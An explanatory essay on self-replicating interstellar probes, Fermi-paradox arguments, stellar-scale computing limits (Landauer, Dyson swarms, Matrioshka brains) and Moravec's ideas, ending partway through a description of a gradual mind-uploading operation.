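Machines that had used up the spare material around the Sun would have to travel to other stars for more. A von Neumann probe is a spacecraft that makes such a journey and then builds copies of itself. Despite the name, there is no sign that von Neumann thought of the idea. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the computer scientist Michael Arbib was the first to suggest it in the scientific literature, in 1974.

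### A new probe every thousand years

Freitas, one of the editors of the NASA lunar study, published the first detailed design in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (1980). He enlarged Daedalus, a fusion-powered spacecraft that members of the British Interplanetary Society had designed to fly past Barnard's star, six light years away, without stopping. Freitas's probe had to land, so it would also have to carry its braking fuel up to cruising speed. It would therefore weigh 10.7 million tonnes at launch, 94 percent of it fuel, and deliver a payload of 1,000 tonnes. It would reach 12 percent of light speed and take about 50 years to get to Barnard's star.

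A 443-tonne seed would then land on a moon of a planet like Jupiter and spend 500 years growing into a 346,000-tonne factory. The factory would spend another 500 years building one new probe, while industrial plants hanging from balloons collected fuel from the planet's atmosphere. Without the growing phase, the seed would need 390,000 years to build the probe.

The seed doubles its mass about every 52 years, far more slowly than the lunar factory, which would copy itself in one year. This is partly because Freitas made cautious assumptions and partly because his probe needs uncommon elements. Its machines would have to mine 3.9 tonnes of ore a second for 500 years, two-thirds of it for molybdenum. He thought that a design using more common elements could be ten times lighter or quicker to copy.

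The number of probes grows only if each factory builds more than one, and Freitas thought a factory might last 5,000 years and launch nine. If each generation travelled six light years and took about 1,050 years to fly and copy itself, the probes would cross the galaxy's 100,000 light years in about 17 million years, after 17,000 generations. The design needs a fusion rocket, which nobody has built, and Freitas offered it only to show that such a probe is plausible. Valdes and Freitas (1980), in *Comparison of reproducing and nonreproducing starprobe strategies for galactic exploration*, found self-copying probes superior for searches of more than 1,000 stars, so a civilisation interested only in nearby stars would have less reason to build them.

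### Tipler's argument from absence

Also in 1980, the physicist Frank Tipler used such probes to argue that humans are the only intelligent species in the galaxy. A Catalan magazine reprinted his paper the next year as *Els éssers intel·ligents extraterrestres no existeixen* (Tipler, 1981). He assumed that any species able to send radio messages between stars has rockets at least as good as ours and has, or will soon have, computers with human-level intelligence.

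Self-copying probes could spread across the galaxy using present rockets. By swinging past Jupiter and then firing its engine close to the Sun, a probe could leave the solar system at about 90 kilometres a second, or 0.03 percent of light speed. It would take over 10,000 years to reach even a nearby star, but its descendants could still cover the galaxy in 300 million years, a small fraction of the galaxy's age of more than 10 billion years.

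A patient species could speed this up by giving the slow first probe plans for faster ones, which the probe would build and fuel at its destination. If probes travel at 5 percent of light speed, stars are five light years apart and each copy takes 100 years to make, then each step takes 200 years and covering the whole galaxy takes 4 million years. Tipler put the initial cost of three slow probes at about three billion dollars, a tenth of the cost of the Apollo programme. This estimate leaves out most of the cost of inventing a self-copying machine, which he expected people to develop for other purposes. He thought people already had the rockets to start exploring the galaxy but lacked the computers.

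He also described how probes could carry a biological species with them, so machines could expand without leaving humans behind. A probe would assemble a fertilised egg from stored genetic information and grow it in an artificial womb, and robots would raise the child in a space habitat.

Tipler concluded from the lack of any known alien probe in the solar system that nobody had sent one, and that no other species in the galaxy could have. Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 with *The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence*. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) recounts their warning that unrestrained probes could become a dangerous infection of the galaxy, and that advanced civilisations might therefore avoid creating them.

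Freitas's figures show why unchecked copying is a worry. If his probes doubled in number every 1,000 years and could get enough material, they would outweigh all the stars in the Milky Way after a little over 100 doublings. Designers could program in a limit, but copying errors could remove it. If one copy in a million lost its limit, about 250,000 probes would be free to multiply by the time there was one at each of the galaxy's 250 billion stars. Freitas expected little evolution in the time needed to explore the galaxy because he thought major changes would take about a million generations, but a probe might lose its limit in a single generation.

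The reply is weak because it requires the same restraint from every civilisation, and from every group within it that is able to launch probes. A civilisation could try to enforce restraint on others, but doing so across a galaxy would require machines at a great many stars.

### Probes that nobody has noticed

Freitas did not accept Tipler's conclusion. In *There Is No Fermi Paradox* (1985), he calls the argument from absence a "sophism". By then he and Francisco Valdes had photographed the regions near the Moon's orbit where a small object could stay for a long time. They found no probe, but their search covered very little of the solar system.

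Even a landing by Freitas's own enormous probe could have escaped notice. Its miners would leave a ring-shaped pit 20 metres deep and at least 20 kilometres in radius. He suggested they might choose a place like Himalia, a small outer moon of Jupiter that is only a few pixels across in the best pictures.

Ivliev describes a much less conspicuous expansion. Probes of 10 kilograms travel at 1 percent of light speed to about 10,000 star systems within 100 light years, one to each system, and each probe builds two or three more. Launching one takes 12.5 gigawatt-hours, which a square kilometre of solar collectors near Earth's orbit could gather in under half a day. Such probes could cross the galaxy in about 10 million years. Ivliev expects that some would have left traces in the solar system, and takes the absence of traces as evidence that no civilisation within range ever reached this stage.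 This evidence is weak, because no survey could find a dormant 10-kilogram machine among the asteroids.

Traces of industry might be easier to find. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, doubts that anyone could distinguish old asteroid mining from natural processes, but thinks the Moon would make a good manufacturing base. Nuclear reactors built there from local materials would leave unusual ratios of thorium to neodymium or barium. Geologists could look for these in lunar samples, although normal ratios would be evidence only against probes that used such reactors.

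### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, extend the argument to other galaxies by asking what it would take to send a self-copying probe to every galaxy a probe could ever reach. They assume that people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature, and that machines can take over any task.

The energy would come from a Dyson swarm, a large number of collectors orbiting the Sun and capturing much of its light. Mercury would supply the material, under these assumptions:

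- The project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
- The collectors turn a third of the sunlight they catch into usable energy.
- A tenth of that energy lifts material off the planet.
- Half of the material is suitable for collectors, and it takes five years to process and put into orbit.

By these figures, a square kilometre of collectors lifts enough material in five years to make nearly 700 more square kilometres. The new collectors lift more material in turn, and Mercury is completely dismantled after 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass removed in the last four years. The planet could supply enough iron for collectors averaging half a millimetre thick over a whole sphere around the Sun.

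The calculation includes only energy. Going from one square kilometre to the full swarm takes about 55 doublings, or one every seven months. Refineries, launchers and robots would have to multiply at the same pace, starting on a planet with no industry. Binder's central estimate of the doubling time for a fully automated American economy is longer, at ten and a half months.

Waste heat is a harder limit. Nine-tenths of the energy goes into processing and losses. If the machines released all of it as heat on Mercury during the last four years of the 31-year schedule, the surface would have to radiate 1.7 billion watts per square metre. That requires a temperature of about 13,000 kelvin, over twice that of the Sun's surface. Even a hundredth of that heat would melt the planet. If the machines did 99 percent of the processing in orbit and kept the surface at about 330°C, the work would take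 roughly 9,000 years. This undermines the schedule but not the larger argument, since the probes would travel for billions of years.

### Launching probes to billions of galaxies

The finished swarm would power fixed launchers, such as lasers or coilguns, which resemble the mass drivers planned for the Moon. Each probe would fly straight to its target galaxy, because a longer trip takes more time but hardly any extra energy. On arrival it would build a new swarm and send probes to the stars there. Two or three generations of probes would therefore reach nearly every star.

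Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the replicator, the part that copies itself, weighs 30 grams. An acorn can weigh as little as one gram and still grow into a tree that makes more acorns. Their upper limit for the replicator is 500 tonnes, about the mass of Freitas's seed.

| | Fission rocket | Fusion rocket | Antimatter rocket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch speed, as a share of light speed | 50% | 80% | 99% |
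| Probe mass at launch | 35 tonnes | 15 tonnes | 5 kg |
| Farthest reach, in today's distances | 4.0 billion light years | 7.6 billion light years | 13.3 billion light years |
| Galaxies within reach | 116 million | 762 million | 4.13 billion |
| Probes sent to each galaxy | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Swarm output needed for all launches | 30 minutes | 6 hours | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| The same with a 500-tonne replicator | 938 years | 11,400 years | 4,390 years |

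Speed matters so much because space is expanding, and a slow probe never catches up with the more distant galaxies.

The six hours in the title are a measure of energy rather than a realistic launch schedule. Launching all the fission probes in half an hour would require 130,000 launches a second, but spreading them over a century would require only one every 14 seconds. A coilgun that accelerated them at 10,000 times Earth's gravity would have to be 140 million kilometres long, nearly the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Lasers or particle beams would accelerate the probes without such a long barrel.

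Braking determines the mass of the probe. A rocket can shed a speed of

v = c × tanh(u × ln(m₀/m₁))

where c is the speed of light, u is the exhaust speed as a fraction of c, m₀ is the mass before braking and m₁ is the mass left afterwards. For fission, Armstrong and Sandberg take u as 0.04. Stopping from half of light speed then takes about a million kilograms of rocket for every kilogram that arrives. If the exhaust were half as fast, the ratio would be a million squared, and the probe would weigh over 30 million tonnes instead of 35.

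Their rocket also shrinks to 30 grams as it burns its own structure, but a fission reaction needs most of a kilogram of uranium to keep going. This problem is easier to fix. If one kilogram remained at the end, the launches would need about 33 times the energy, which is still less than the swarm produces in a day.

The other danger is dust. At 99 percent of light speed, a grain weighing 1.5 billionths of a gram hits as hard as a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that about one probe in 31 would survive the longest trips, so their plan sends 40. With ten times as much dust, only one in about 700 trillion would survive. They say this would make it difficult to get beyond our local group of galaxies, but by their own formula, cutting the distance to a tenth would restore the original odds, and that still leaves a range of over a billion light years.

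These odds depend on the probe travelling as a rod with a cross-section of only one square centimetre. Thirty-five tonnes of uranium in that shape would be 18 kilometres long. In the paper's dust model, a fission probe with a cross-section of one square metre would meet about 500 dangerous grains on its longest trip, so it would need a shield that the design doesn't include.

Armstrong and Sandberg consider dust and rocket efficiency the plan's weakest points. They left out some possible improvements, such as braking against a galaxy's magnetic field with a magnetic sail. A working sail would eliminate the need for most of the fuel, and so most of the probe's bulk.

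If humans could do this, older civilisations could have done it already. Probes travelling at half the speed of light could have reached the Milky Way from 2.6 million galaxies if they had set out two billion years ago. At 99 percent of light speed and with a start five billion years ago, they could have come from 388 million galaxies. Any explanation of why we have seen no probes must therefore cover civilisations in those galaxies as well as in our own.

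### Why exponential growth must end

The speed of light limits how fast machines can reach new material. If the frontier moves outwards at a steady speed v for a time t, the volume inside it is

V = (4/3) × π × (vt)³

and the volume grows each year by a fraction

(dV/dt) / V = 3/t

A faster frontier encloses more space, but the enclosed volume doesn't grow at a higher percentage rate, because the speed cancels out. After 1,000 years of expansion, the volume grows by 0.3 percent a year and takes about 260 years to double. After a million years, doubling takes about 260,000 years.

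An economy growing at today's 3 percent a year would outpace the frontier after a century. One that doubled every year would do so after just over four years, about the time light takes to reach the nearest star. It could keep doubling for a while on material it had not yet used, but would then have to slow to the frontier's pace.

Growth with the cube of time also overstates expansion within the Milky Way, which is a disc. Once the frontier has spread well beyond the disc's thickness of about 1,000 light years, the number of stars inside it grows only with the square of time. Growth is cubic again between galaxies, until the remaining galaxies recede beyond reach. Further growth would then require using the same matter more densely.

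### Racing to the next star

Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) considers who would be living at the frontier of interstellar colonisation. No one owns a star before arriving there, so colonists who show restraint mainly help their rivals. If some colonists conserve a star system's resources while others strip it to launch faster ships, the second group reaches the next star first. Its descendants tend to behave the same way, so after many steps the frontier belongs to colonists who leave little for anyone behind them, even if the civilisation they came from would have disapproved.

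The rocket equation shows how wasteful the race could become. A fission rocket that must brake to a stop from 80 percent of light speed needs about a million times the mass of one that brakes from 50 percent, but it arrives only seven and a half years earlier on a trip of ten light years.

Armstrong and Sandberg reply that the selection Hanson describes requires many short jumps. If probes fly directly to their targets, habits can change over only two or three generations, so the founders are more likely to keep control. This addresses the worry about gradual change, but not the one about competition at the start. If several groups launch from the same solar system, the fastest still arrive first, so each has a reason to burn more of that system's resources. Sandberg told 80,000 Hours that people may want to settle some rules for all their descendants before they become too spread out to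 coordinate.

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), Hanson and three co-authors model civilisations that expand and visibly change what they occupy. They assume that intelligent life requires several very unlikely steps, so the chance that a planet has produced it rises as a power of time. With six steps, for example, a planet with twice as much time has 64 times the chance. Since many small stars will shine for trillions of years, most intelligent life should appear far in the future. The forum post *Optimistic resolution of the Fermi paradox* explains that this would put humanity in the earliest 1 percent of such civilisations.

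Hanson and his co-authors explain this early date by arguing that expanding civilisations will fill the universe and prevent new ones from arising, so any civilisation that evolves independently must do so before the expanding ones arrive. Hanson's team estimates that expanding civilisations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe's volume, and that humanity could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

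On this model, we don't see expanding civilisations because they travel nearly as fast as their light. If a civilisation a billion light years away expanded at half of light speed, the galaxies it had altered would be visible here for a billion years before it arrived. At 99 percent of light speed, they would be visible for only about 10 million years, so few observers would live during that period. The model depends heavily on humanity having appeared surprisingly early. If planets around small, long-lived stars rarely produce intelligence, our early appearance may be much less surprising.

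### The empty sky

A Dyson swarm would have to shed the energy it captures as heat, so it would glow in the infrared. Ellery reports that searches with two infrared satellites found no Dyson swarms. A 2015 survey of about 100,000 galaxies found none that gave off more than 85 percent of its starlight as waste heat. In 2024 astronomers picked out seven candidates among five million stars, but others soon found radio sources close to three of them. These are probably dusty background galaxies, which could account for the infrared light. Machines that capture most of a galaxy's light must therefore be rare or absent nearby, though a few swarms could easily have escaped these searches.

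The simplest explanation for the silence is that civilisations are rare. Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argue that estimates of their number don't reflect how little anyone knows about the origin of life. If the galaxy were equally likely to contain 1,000 other civilisations or none, the average would be 500, but finding it empty would be no surprise. If civilisations are rare, the silence is no evidence that machine expansion fails, and machines from Earth could have billions of galaxies to themselves.

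A less comforting possibility is that civilisations are common but die out before they expand. Advanced AI is one proposed cause, but it explains the lack of visible expansion only if the machines also die out or stay where they are, since machines that replaced their makers could build probes just as well. So if civilisations are common, the fact that we see no expansion is evidence that they are not usually succeeded by machines that expand conspicuously.

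If expansion is common but quiet, the probes may already be here. Armstrong and Sandberg think that taking over the universe discreetly would be only slightly harder than doing it openly. A civilisation might station probes everywhere only to stop rivals or its own breakaway groups from taking over. Machines from Earth might then meet resistance as soon as they tried to expand, with no earlier sign of it in the sky.

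Restraint is harder to believe as a complete explanation, because a single exception could fill the galaxy. But Tipler's restatement, *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007), goes too far in assuming that expansion never stops once it begins. Ivliev describes a model by Geoffrey Landis in which colonies have a limited range and some choose not to found new ones. If too few colonies found new ones, expansion leaves large regions empty, and Earth could be in one.

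Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, suggests that falling birth rates end civilisations, and that their machines then stop because they are only tools and never become conscious. But a probe does not need consciousness to copy itself. Freitas's probe would follow stored instructions, even if its makers were long dead. People on Earth can choose not to launch such probes, but only while they control who can launch one.

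The last explanation is that such probes don't work. *Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes and Runaway Growth Reconsidered* (Ashworth, 2022) examines claims that they must fail after a certain number of generations. Copying errors alone need not stop them. If each factory launches nine probes, the number of working factories keeps growing as long as more than one probe in nine founds another working factory. A more basic obstacle would be a part that no small seed can make, or a machine that cannot survive centuries in space. Either could keep machines out of other star systems without stopping them from taking over this one, where a missing part is at most a few years' flight away.

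## Moravec's conversion of matter into computation

Machines with no new territory to claim can still grow by doing more with the matter they already have. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec (1992) expects this process to eventually turn the inhabited part of the universe into one vast computer network, where "every bit of activity is a meaningful computation". He estimates how many people such a network could store, but doesn't check whether there is enough energy to run them.

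### Why growth turns inwards

In Moravec's account, robots begin as homesteaders who develop raw matter. As their territory expands, a smaller share of it lies near the frontier. Robots in the interior have neighbours on every side, so they can gain only by taking a neighbour's matter or by using their own more finely.

Moravec imagines a market in which programs pay for memory and computing time with the products of their work. Some convert undeveloped matter or design better computers, while others act as agents, banks or artists. Programs that earn less than they cost to run shrink and disappear, or merge with others.

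But a program that owned its memory outright would pay no rent, and if its ownership were secure, it could leave a moon unconverted. The pressure to convert everything therefore depends on taxes, the cost of defence, or neighbours who seize idle matter, as Moravec's Exes do. A society with strong property rights might stop well short of complete conversion.

Faster thought also makes expansion less attractive. A message can't travel faster than light, so the faster a mind thinks, the longer it seems to wait for a reply. Moravec mentions hardware on which one second would feel like a year. At that speed, a signal would seem to take seven weeks to go round the Earth, 1.3 years to reach the Moon, 500 years to reach the Sun and over 130 million years to reach the nearest star. Moravec adds that denser storage puts more "cyber-stuff" between any two points, so the network seems to expand from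 the inside.

### How many people the solar system could store

Moravec bases his estimate on what he calls conventional physics, with one bit for every hundred atoms.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms in the solar system | Moravec's figure | 10⁵⁶ |
| Bits they could store | 10⁵⁶ / 100 | 10⁵⁴ |
| Bits for a person with body and surroundings | 10¹⁵ for the brain × 1,000 | 10¹⁸ |
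| Bits for a city of a million people | 10¹⁸ × 10⁶ | 10²⁴ |
| Cities in the solar system | 10⁵⁴ / 10²⁴ | 10³⁰ |
| Cities in a galaxy of 10¹¹ stars | 10³⁰ × 10¹¹ | 10⁴¹ |
| Cities in 10¹¹ galaxies | 10⁴¹ × 10¹¹ | 10⁵² |

Moravec mistakenly gives the last figure as 10⁵¹. He points out that one solar system could hold far more cities than the 10²² stars he estimates are in the visible universe.

Moravec's estimate of storage density is conservative. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), Seth Lloyd notes that experimental quantum computers already store bits on single atoms. Moravec cites a calculation by the physicist Jacob Bekenstein that suggests an upper limit of about a megabyte for something with the mass and volume of a hydrogen atom. The thousandfold allowance for a body and surroundings is only a guess, and Moravec thinks an artificial mind could do without most of it.

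The bigger problem is that nearly all of the solar system's atoms are in the Sun, and only about one in a thousand of those is heavier than helium. Hydrogen and helium are gases at room temperature, and helium forms almost no compounds, so neither is a promising material for memory chips. Lifting the Sun's matter out of its own gravity would take as much energy as the Sun now emits in tens of millions of years, and would also end the sunlight that was supposed to power the computers.

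### Whether sunlight could run them

Suppose the Sun somehow keeps shining while its atoms serve as memory. Moravec's 10³⁰ cities contain 10³⁶ people, so each person's share of the power is

3.8 × 10²⁶ W / 10³⁶ = 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ W

At 300 K, or about 27°C, the Landauer limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules for each bit erased. Each person can therefore erase

3.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ / (2.9 × 10⁻²¹) = 1.3 × 10¹¹ bits a second

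Moravec later estimated the brain's computing power at 10¹⁴ instructions a second. If each instruction erases one bit, these people would have to live about 760 times slower than real time. Alternatively, about 1.3 × 10³³ of them could live at normal speed while the rest stayed in storage. If each instruction erased a hundred bits, everyone would have to live a hundred times slower still. The calculation also leaves out the computing needed for their surroundings.

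The result depends heavily on how much matter becomes memory:

| Matter used as memory | Atoms | People stored | Fastest speed on all the Sun's power, at 300 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec's whole solar system | 10⁵⁶ | 10³⁶ | 760 times slower than real time |
| All the planets | 10⁵⁴ | 10³⁴ | 8 times slower |
| The four rocky planets | 3 × 10⁵⁰ | 3 × 10³⁰ | Over 400 times faster |

If machines used only the rocky planets, they would run short of memory before energy. Moravec's total would require more energy than is available because it includes the Sun's atoms.

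Taking the Sun apart would save its hydrogen as fuel for fusion reactors. Running all 10³⁶ people at normal speed would take 760 times the Sun's present output and use up the hydrogen in roughly 100 million years. The machines would need a radiating surface wider than Neptune's orbit to shed the heat at 300 K.

All these figures assume computers that use the thermodynamic minimum of energy. A current AI server uses roughly ten kilowatts to do 3 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At that efficiency, 10¹⁴ operations a second take about 30 watts, close to what a human brain uses, and the Sun could support about 10²⁵ people. That is one hundred-billionth of Moravec's total, but more than a quadrillion times the present population.

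The faster people think, the more power each of them uses and the fewer people a given supply can support. If everyone experienced a year every second, as in Moravec's example, each person would use over 30 million times as much power, and sunlight could support fewer people by the same factor.

### What colder computers cost

The minimum energy needed to erase a bit, called the Landauer limit, is proportional to temperature, so a joule can erase ten times as many bits at 30 K as at 300 K. But a surface radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so the colder computer needs 10,000 times the area to radiate the same power.

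Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, works this out for a shell of computers that surrounds a star and catches all its light. The most bits it can erase each second is

r = (4/3) × L / (kT ln 2) × (1 − T/T★)

where L is the star's power output, T is the temperature of the shell and T★ is that of the star's surface. The factor of 4/3 comes from the way radiation carries entropy, and the last factor allows for the entropy that arrives with the starlight. At 300 K the formula gives about a quarter more than the simpler calculation above.

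A shell at 300 K would be a little larger than the orbit of Mars. At 30 K it would be nearly six times as far from the Sun as Neptune, and a signal would take two days to cross it. According to Wright, a shell one centimetre thick at Earth's distance from the Sun would require roughly an Earth mass of material. The material of all the planets would make a 30 K shell about as thick as two sheets of paper.

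Wright finds that doubling the mass of a large shell increases its computing by only about 20 percent. If there is too little mass to surround the star, it computes most when placed as close as the machinery can withstand, because the extra light adds more computing than a colder orbit's greater efficiency would. Cooling alone could not bring Moravec's 10³⁶ people up to normal speed either, because that would take a temperature of about 0.4 K, and the background radiation left over from the Big Bang keeps even empty space at 2.7 K.

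### Matrioshka brains

In *Matrioshka Brains*, Bradbury (1999) proposed nesting the shells like Russian dolls. The innermost shell would run on starlight, and each of the others on waste heat from the shell inside it. The shells would consist largely of what Darling, in *Matrioshka brain*, calls "computronium", material engineered atom by atom to process information.

In a 1999 mailing-list message, *Reversible computing & MBrains*, Bradbury listed several candidate materials rather than a single best one. They included titanium carbide, diamond and silicon, each with its own maximum working temperature. Every layer would orbit as close to the star as it could without overheating, to shorten the distance messages travelled between computers. He suspected that shortages of particular elements, such as the gallium and arsenic in some semiconductors, would limit some layers.

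Wright shows that nesting gains nothing for computers at the Landauer limit. Leaving out the constants, an inner shell at temperature T₁ and an outer one at T₂ together do this much computing:

(1/T₁ − 1/T★) + (1/T₂ − 1/T₁) = 1/T₂ − 1/T★

The inner shell's temperature cancels out, and the total equals what the outer shell could have done alone. If the machines that extract energy from the light are imperfect, inner shells reduce the total.

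But this result applies only to nearly perfect computers. Today's machines use far more energy than the Landauer limit, and cooling them to a tenth of their temperature would not let them do ten times as much computation. Their output would depend on how much usable energy the shells can extract, which nesting increases. By Wright's calculation, five shells at temperatures from 1,000 K down to 10 K could together do 3.56 times as much work as the star's whole output, because each shell reuses the same energy at a lower temperature. A single shell can't do even as much work as the star's output. Bradbury's design therefore makes sense for the computers that engineers are likely to build first, but would become pointless as computers approached perfection.

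### Computing without erasing

The other way to get around the Landauer limit is to avoid erasing bits. As Lloyd explains, Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can do any calculation in reversible steps. It keeps its intermediate results, copies out the answer and then runs the calculation backwards, which clears its memory without erasing any bits. Moravec's 10³⁶ people could live at normal speed on sunlight if their computers erased a bit in only one of every 760 instructions.

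This would take extra memory for the intermediate results and extra steps to undo them. It is also slow. Krauss and Starkman's *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* points out that the heat approaches zero only if the computer has unlimited time. Computers also make mistakes, and correcting an error means discarding a bit, which releases the full Landauer heat. A mind that keeps taking in new experiences will eventually have to forget some old ones, which takes energy too. Reversible computing might still close a gap of 760, since a gap of that size leaves room for a good deal of forgetting.

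### One kilogram at the limits of physics

Lloyd asks what a one-kilogram computer in a volume of one litre could do if engineers had complete control over its matter. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for any system to change into a distinguishably different state, and the time is shorter when the system has more energy. The maximum speed is

operations per second = 2E / (πħ)

where E is the energy available and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. If all the computer's mass becomes usable energy, E is 9 × 10¹⁶ joules and the result is 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Dividing the energy among more processors doesn't change the total, since each processor then works more slowly.

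That is about five times what Moravec's 10³⁶ people would need to live at normal speed. But the kilogram couldn't hold them all, because Lloyd estimates its memory at 2 × 10³¹ bits, enough for only 20 trillion people with their surroundings.

No one knows how to build this machine. Its memory would be a plasma at about 600 million degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if it made fewer than one mistake in ten billion operations, removing the errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun produces. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* puts the machine's maximum speed a thousand to a billion times below Lloyd's figure, depending on how much of the work it does in parallel.

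Ordinary solid matter is a more useful guide. Lloyd estimates that a kilogram could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second if each atomic nucleus stored one bit. If each operation erased one bit at 300 K, the Sun's entire power output could run only about 13,000 tonnes of this material.

About 13,000 tonnes of processors could use all the sunlight, so converting another planet into processors would add no speed. The planet would be more useful as memory, solar collectors or radiators, most of which would do no computing. This weakens Moravec's picture of a solar system in which every atom computes.

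### Thinking for ever on a finite supply

Moravec describes his cyberspace as having ever more capacity and lasting ever longer. In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson had gone further, arguing that life could have an infinite number of thoughts using a finite amount of energy. Krauss and Starkman explain his reasoning and then dispute it.

Dyson assumed that a mind depends on its structure, not its material. A copy at half the temperature would then think the same thoughts at half the speed. It would produce a quarter of the heat each second, so each thought would use half as much energy.

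There is a limit to how far this can go, because matter becomes worse at radiating heat as it gets colder. Dyson's solution was hibernation. The creature wakes for a shrinking fraction of the time and goes on radiating while it sleeps. If its temperature falls with time as t⁻ᵖ and the fraction of time it spends awake falls at the same rate, then up to time t

total experience grows as ∫ t⁻²ᵖ dt

total energy used grows as ∫ t⁻³ᵖ dt

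With p = 0.4, total experience grows without limit, as t⁰·², while total energy use approaches a fixed limit. Any p above 1/3 and up to 1/2 also gives unlimited experience from finite energy.

The universe also has to cool at least as fast as the creature. *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe* confirms that it would if ordinary and dark matter dominated the universe's expansion. But in 1998 astronomers found that the expansion is accelerating. If the cause is a constant energy of empty space, space never gets colder than about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ K, and hibernation can't go on forever.

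Krauss and Starkman argue that Dyson's plan would fail even without this floor. A civilisation can collect only a finite amount of energy and matter. Its alarm clocks need power, and eventually one will break while everybody is asleep. A finite memory also has only a finite number of states, so an immortal mind would end up repeating itself. According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Dyson answered that analog computers could avoid the problem, but his scheme still fails if the acceleration continues. There are hints in recent galaxy surveys that the acceleration may be weakening, so that part of the dispute is not quite settled.

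The deadline hardly matters for Moravec's scenario, because Krauss and Starkman allow life more than 10⁵⁰ years. The gain from waiting matters more, because a joule used at the lowest possible temperature would erase about 10³² times as many bits as one used at 300 K. A patient civilisation would therefore save its fuel and do most of its thinking in the distant future. Waiting would be too risky for Moravec's competing programs, since whoever used the fuel first could take it from those who were saving it.

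### Living in a replay

At the end of *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec argues that his readers are probably already inside such a network. He expects the minds of the far future to be as far above humans as humans are above bacteria. But people occasionally think about bacteria, and a future mind might occasionally recall the human past. If it did so in enough detail, the people it remembered would be "as alive there as anywhere". A tiny share of the network's capacity would be enough to replay all of human history many times, with variations. Moravec concludes that the present moment is almost certainly one of these replays, and most likely one that never happened physically.

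Energy is a serious constraint on Moravec's population estimate, but not on simulating human history. About 100 billion people have ever lived. If they lived for 50 years on average and their brains ran at 10¹⁴ instructions a second, all their thinking comes to 1.6 × 10³⁴ instructions. At the Landauer limit and 300 K, that takes about 5 × 10¹³ joules. A millionth of the Sun's output could therefore power about eight million complete histories every second, excluding the energy needed to simulate people's surroundings.

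Moravec's argument is weakest in assuming that future minds would want to simulate human history in full detail. The only reason he gives is that they would easily have enough computing power. People think about bacteria without recreating their lives molecule by molecule, because a rough idea is enough. Future minds might likewise study human history through summaries that contain no conscious people.

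The philosopher Nick Bostrom's simulation argument of 2003 does not depend on a prediction about what future minds will want. He asks what share of all human-like histories are simulated. If a fraction F of civilisations like ours go on to simulate their ancestors, and each of them runs N histories on average, the share is

FN / (FN + 1)

If one civilisation in a thousand ran a million simulated histories, FN would be 1,000 and about 99.9 percent of all histories would be simulated. So at least one of three things must be true: almost all civilisations like ours die out before they can run such simulations, almost none of those that survive choose to run them, or we are almost certainly in a simulation ourselves. Moravec in effect rules out the first two and asserts the third. Bostrom thought the evidence did not strongly favour any of them and suggested dividing one's belief roughly evenly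 among the three.

Both arguments assume that simulated people would be conscious, and that we should reason as if we might be any of the people who have experiences like ours. Critics also object that the conclusion would undermine the evidence for it. The estimates of what future computers can do come from the physics we observe, and if we are in a simulation, that physics may be weak evidence about the world outside it.

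### Who decides what is meaningful

Moravec writes that only a minute part of today's matter does "interesting work". In one sense all matter already computes, since every physical system registers and processes information just by existing, as Lloyd notes in *Computational capacity of the universe*. He calculates that the universe can have performed at most 10¹²⁰ operations on 10⁹⁰ bits, "if one chooses to regard" it as performing a computation. Turning a rock into computronium therefore replaces its unused processes with ones that somebody wants, and "meaningful" computation has to be meaningful to someone.

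Taken literally, Moravec's later views imply that matter doesn't need to be converted at all. In passages that organism.earth has collected from his writing on simulation, he holds that the inhabitants of a simulated world experience their lives whether or not anyone outside can see them, and that such a world can be "implemented in any way at all". An untouched rock could therefore already contain every city in his estimate, given a complicated enough code for interpreting its atoms.

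The usual reply, given by the philosopher David Chalmers, is that a system runs a program only if it would also have responded correctly to different inputs. A rock fails this test because the code only relabels whatever its atoms happened to do. On that view, a computer does something the rock doesn't, so converting matter into computers makes a real difference. But the test can't show that the computer's work is worth more than the rock, since a program that counts upwards for ever passes it just as a weather forecasting program does.

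In the market that Moravec describes, customers decide what is valuable. He says that some works of art would be valuable only because certain buyers wanted them for idiosyncratic reasons. This standard permits computation that is useless in itself, as Bitcoin mining already shows. Computers make enormous numbers of guesses because the currency's rules reward their owners for the effort. A forest or an unmined moon has no value in such a market unless somebody trades enough memory and computing time to have it left alone.

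## Moving a human mind into a machine

Moravec (1989) does not want to spend the future in retirement while machines make all the discoveries. In *After Life*, adapted from his book *Mind Children*, he looks for a way to keep up with them. Genetic engineering would still leave people made of protein, with neurons that switch less than a thousand times a second, and a human brain in a robot body would be no cleverer than before. He concludes that the mind would have to leave the brain.

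If people can survive being moved into a machine, a machine future can transform everyone who makes the move. If the machine only believes that it is the original person, it is a successor, however human it seems.

### The operation

The patient is awake throughout, with the skull numbed. A robot surgeon places a hand full of microscopic instruments on the surface of the brain. A cable connects the hand to a computer powerful enough to run a human mind. The surgeon then works down through the brain, one layer at a time:

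1. The hand scans the top few millimetres, mapping their chemistry and recording the pulses that pass between neurons.
2. The surgeon writes a program that models the uppermost layer and gives it the same inputs as the living tissue.
3. The patient and the surgeon compare the two sets of outputs on a screen, and the surgeon adjusts the program until they match almost perfectly.
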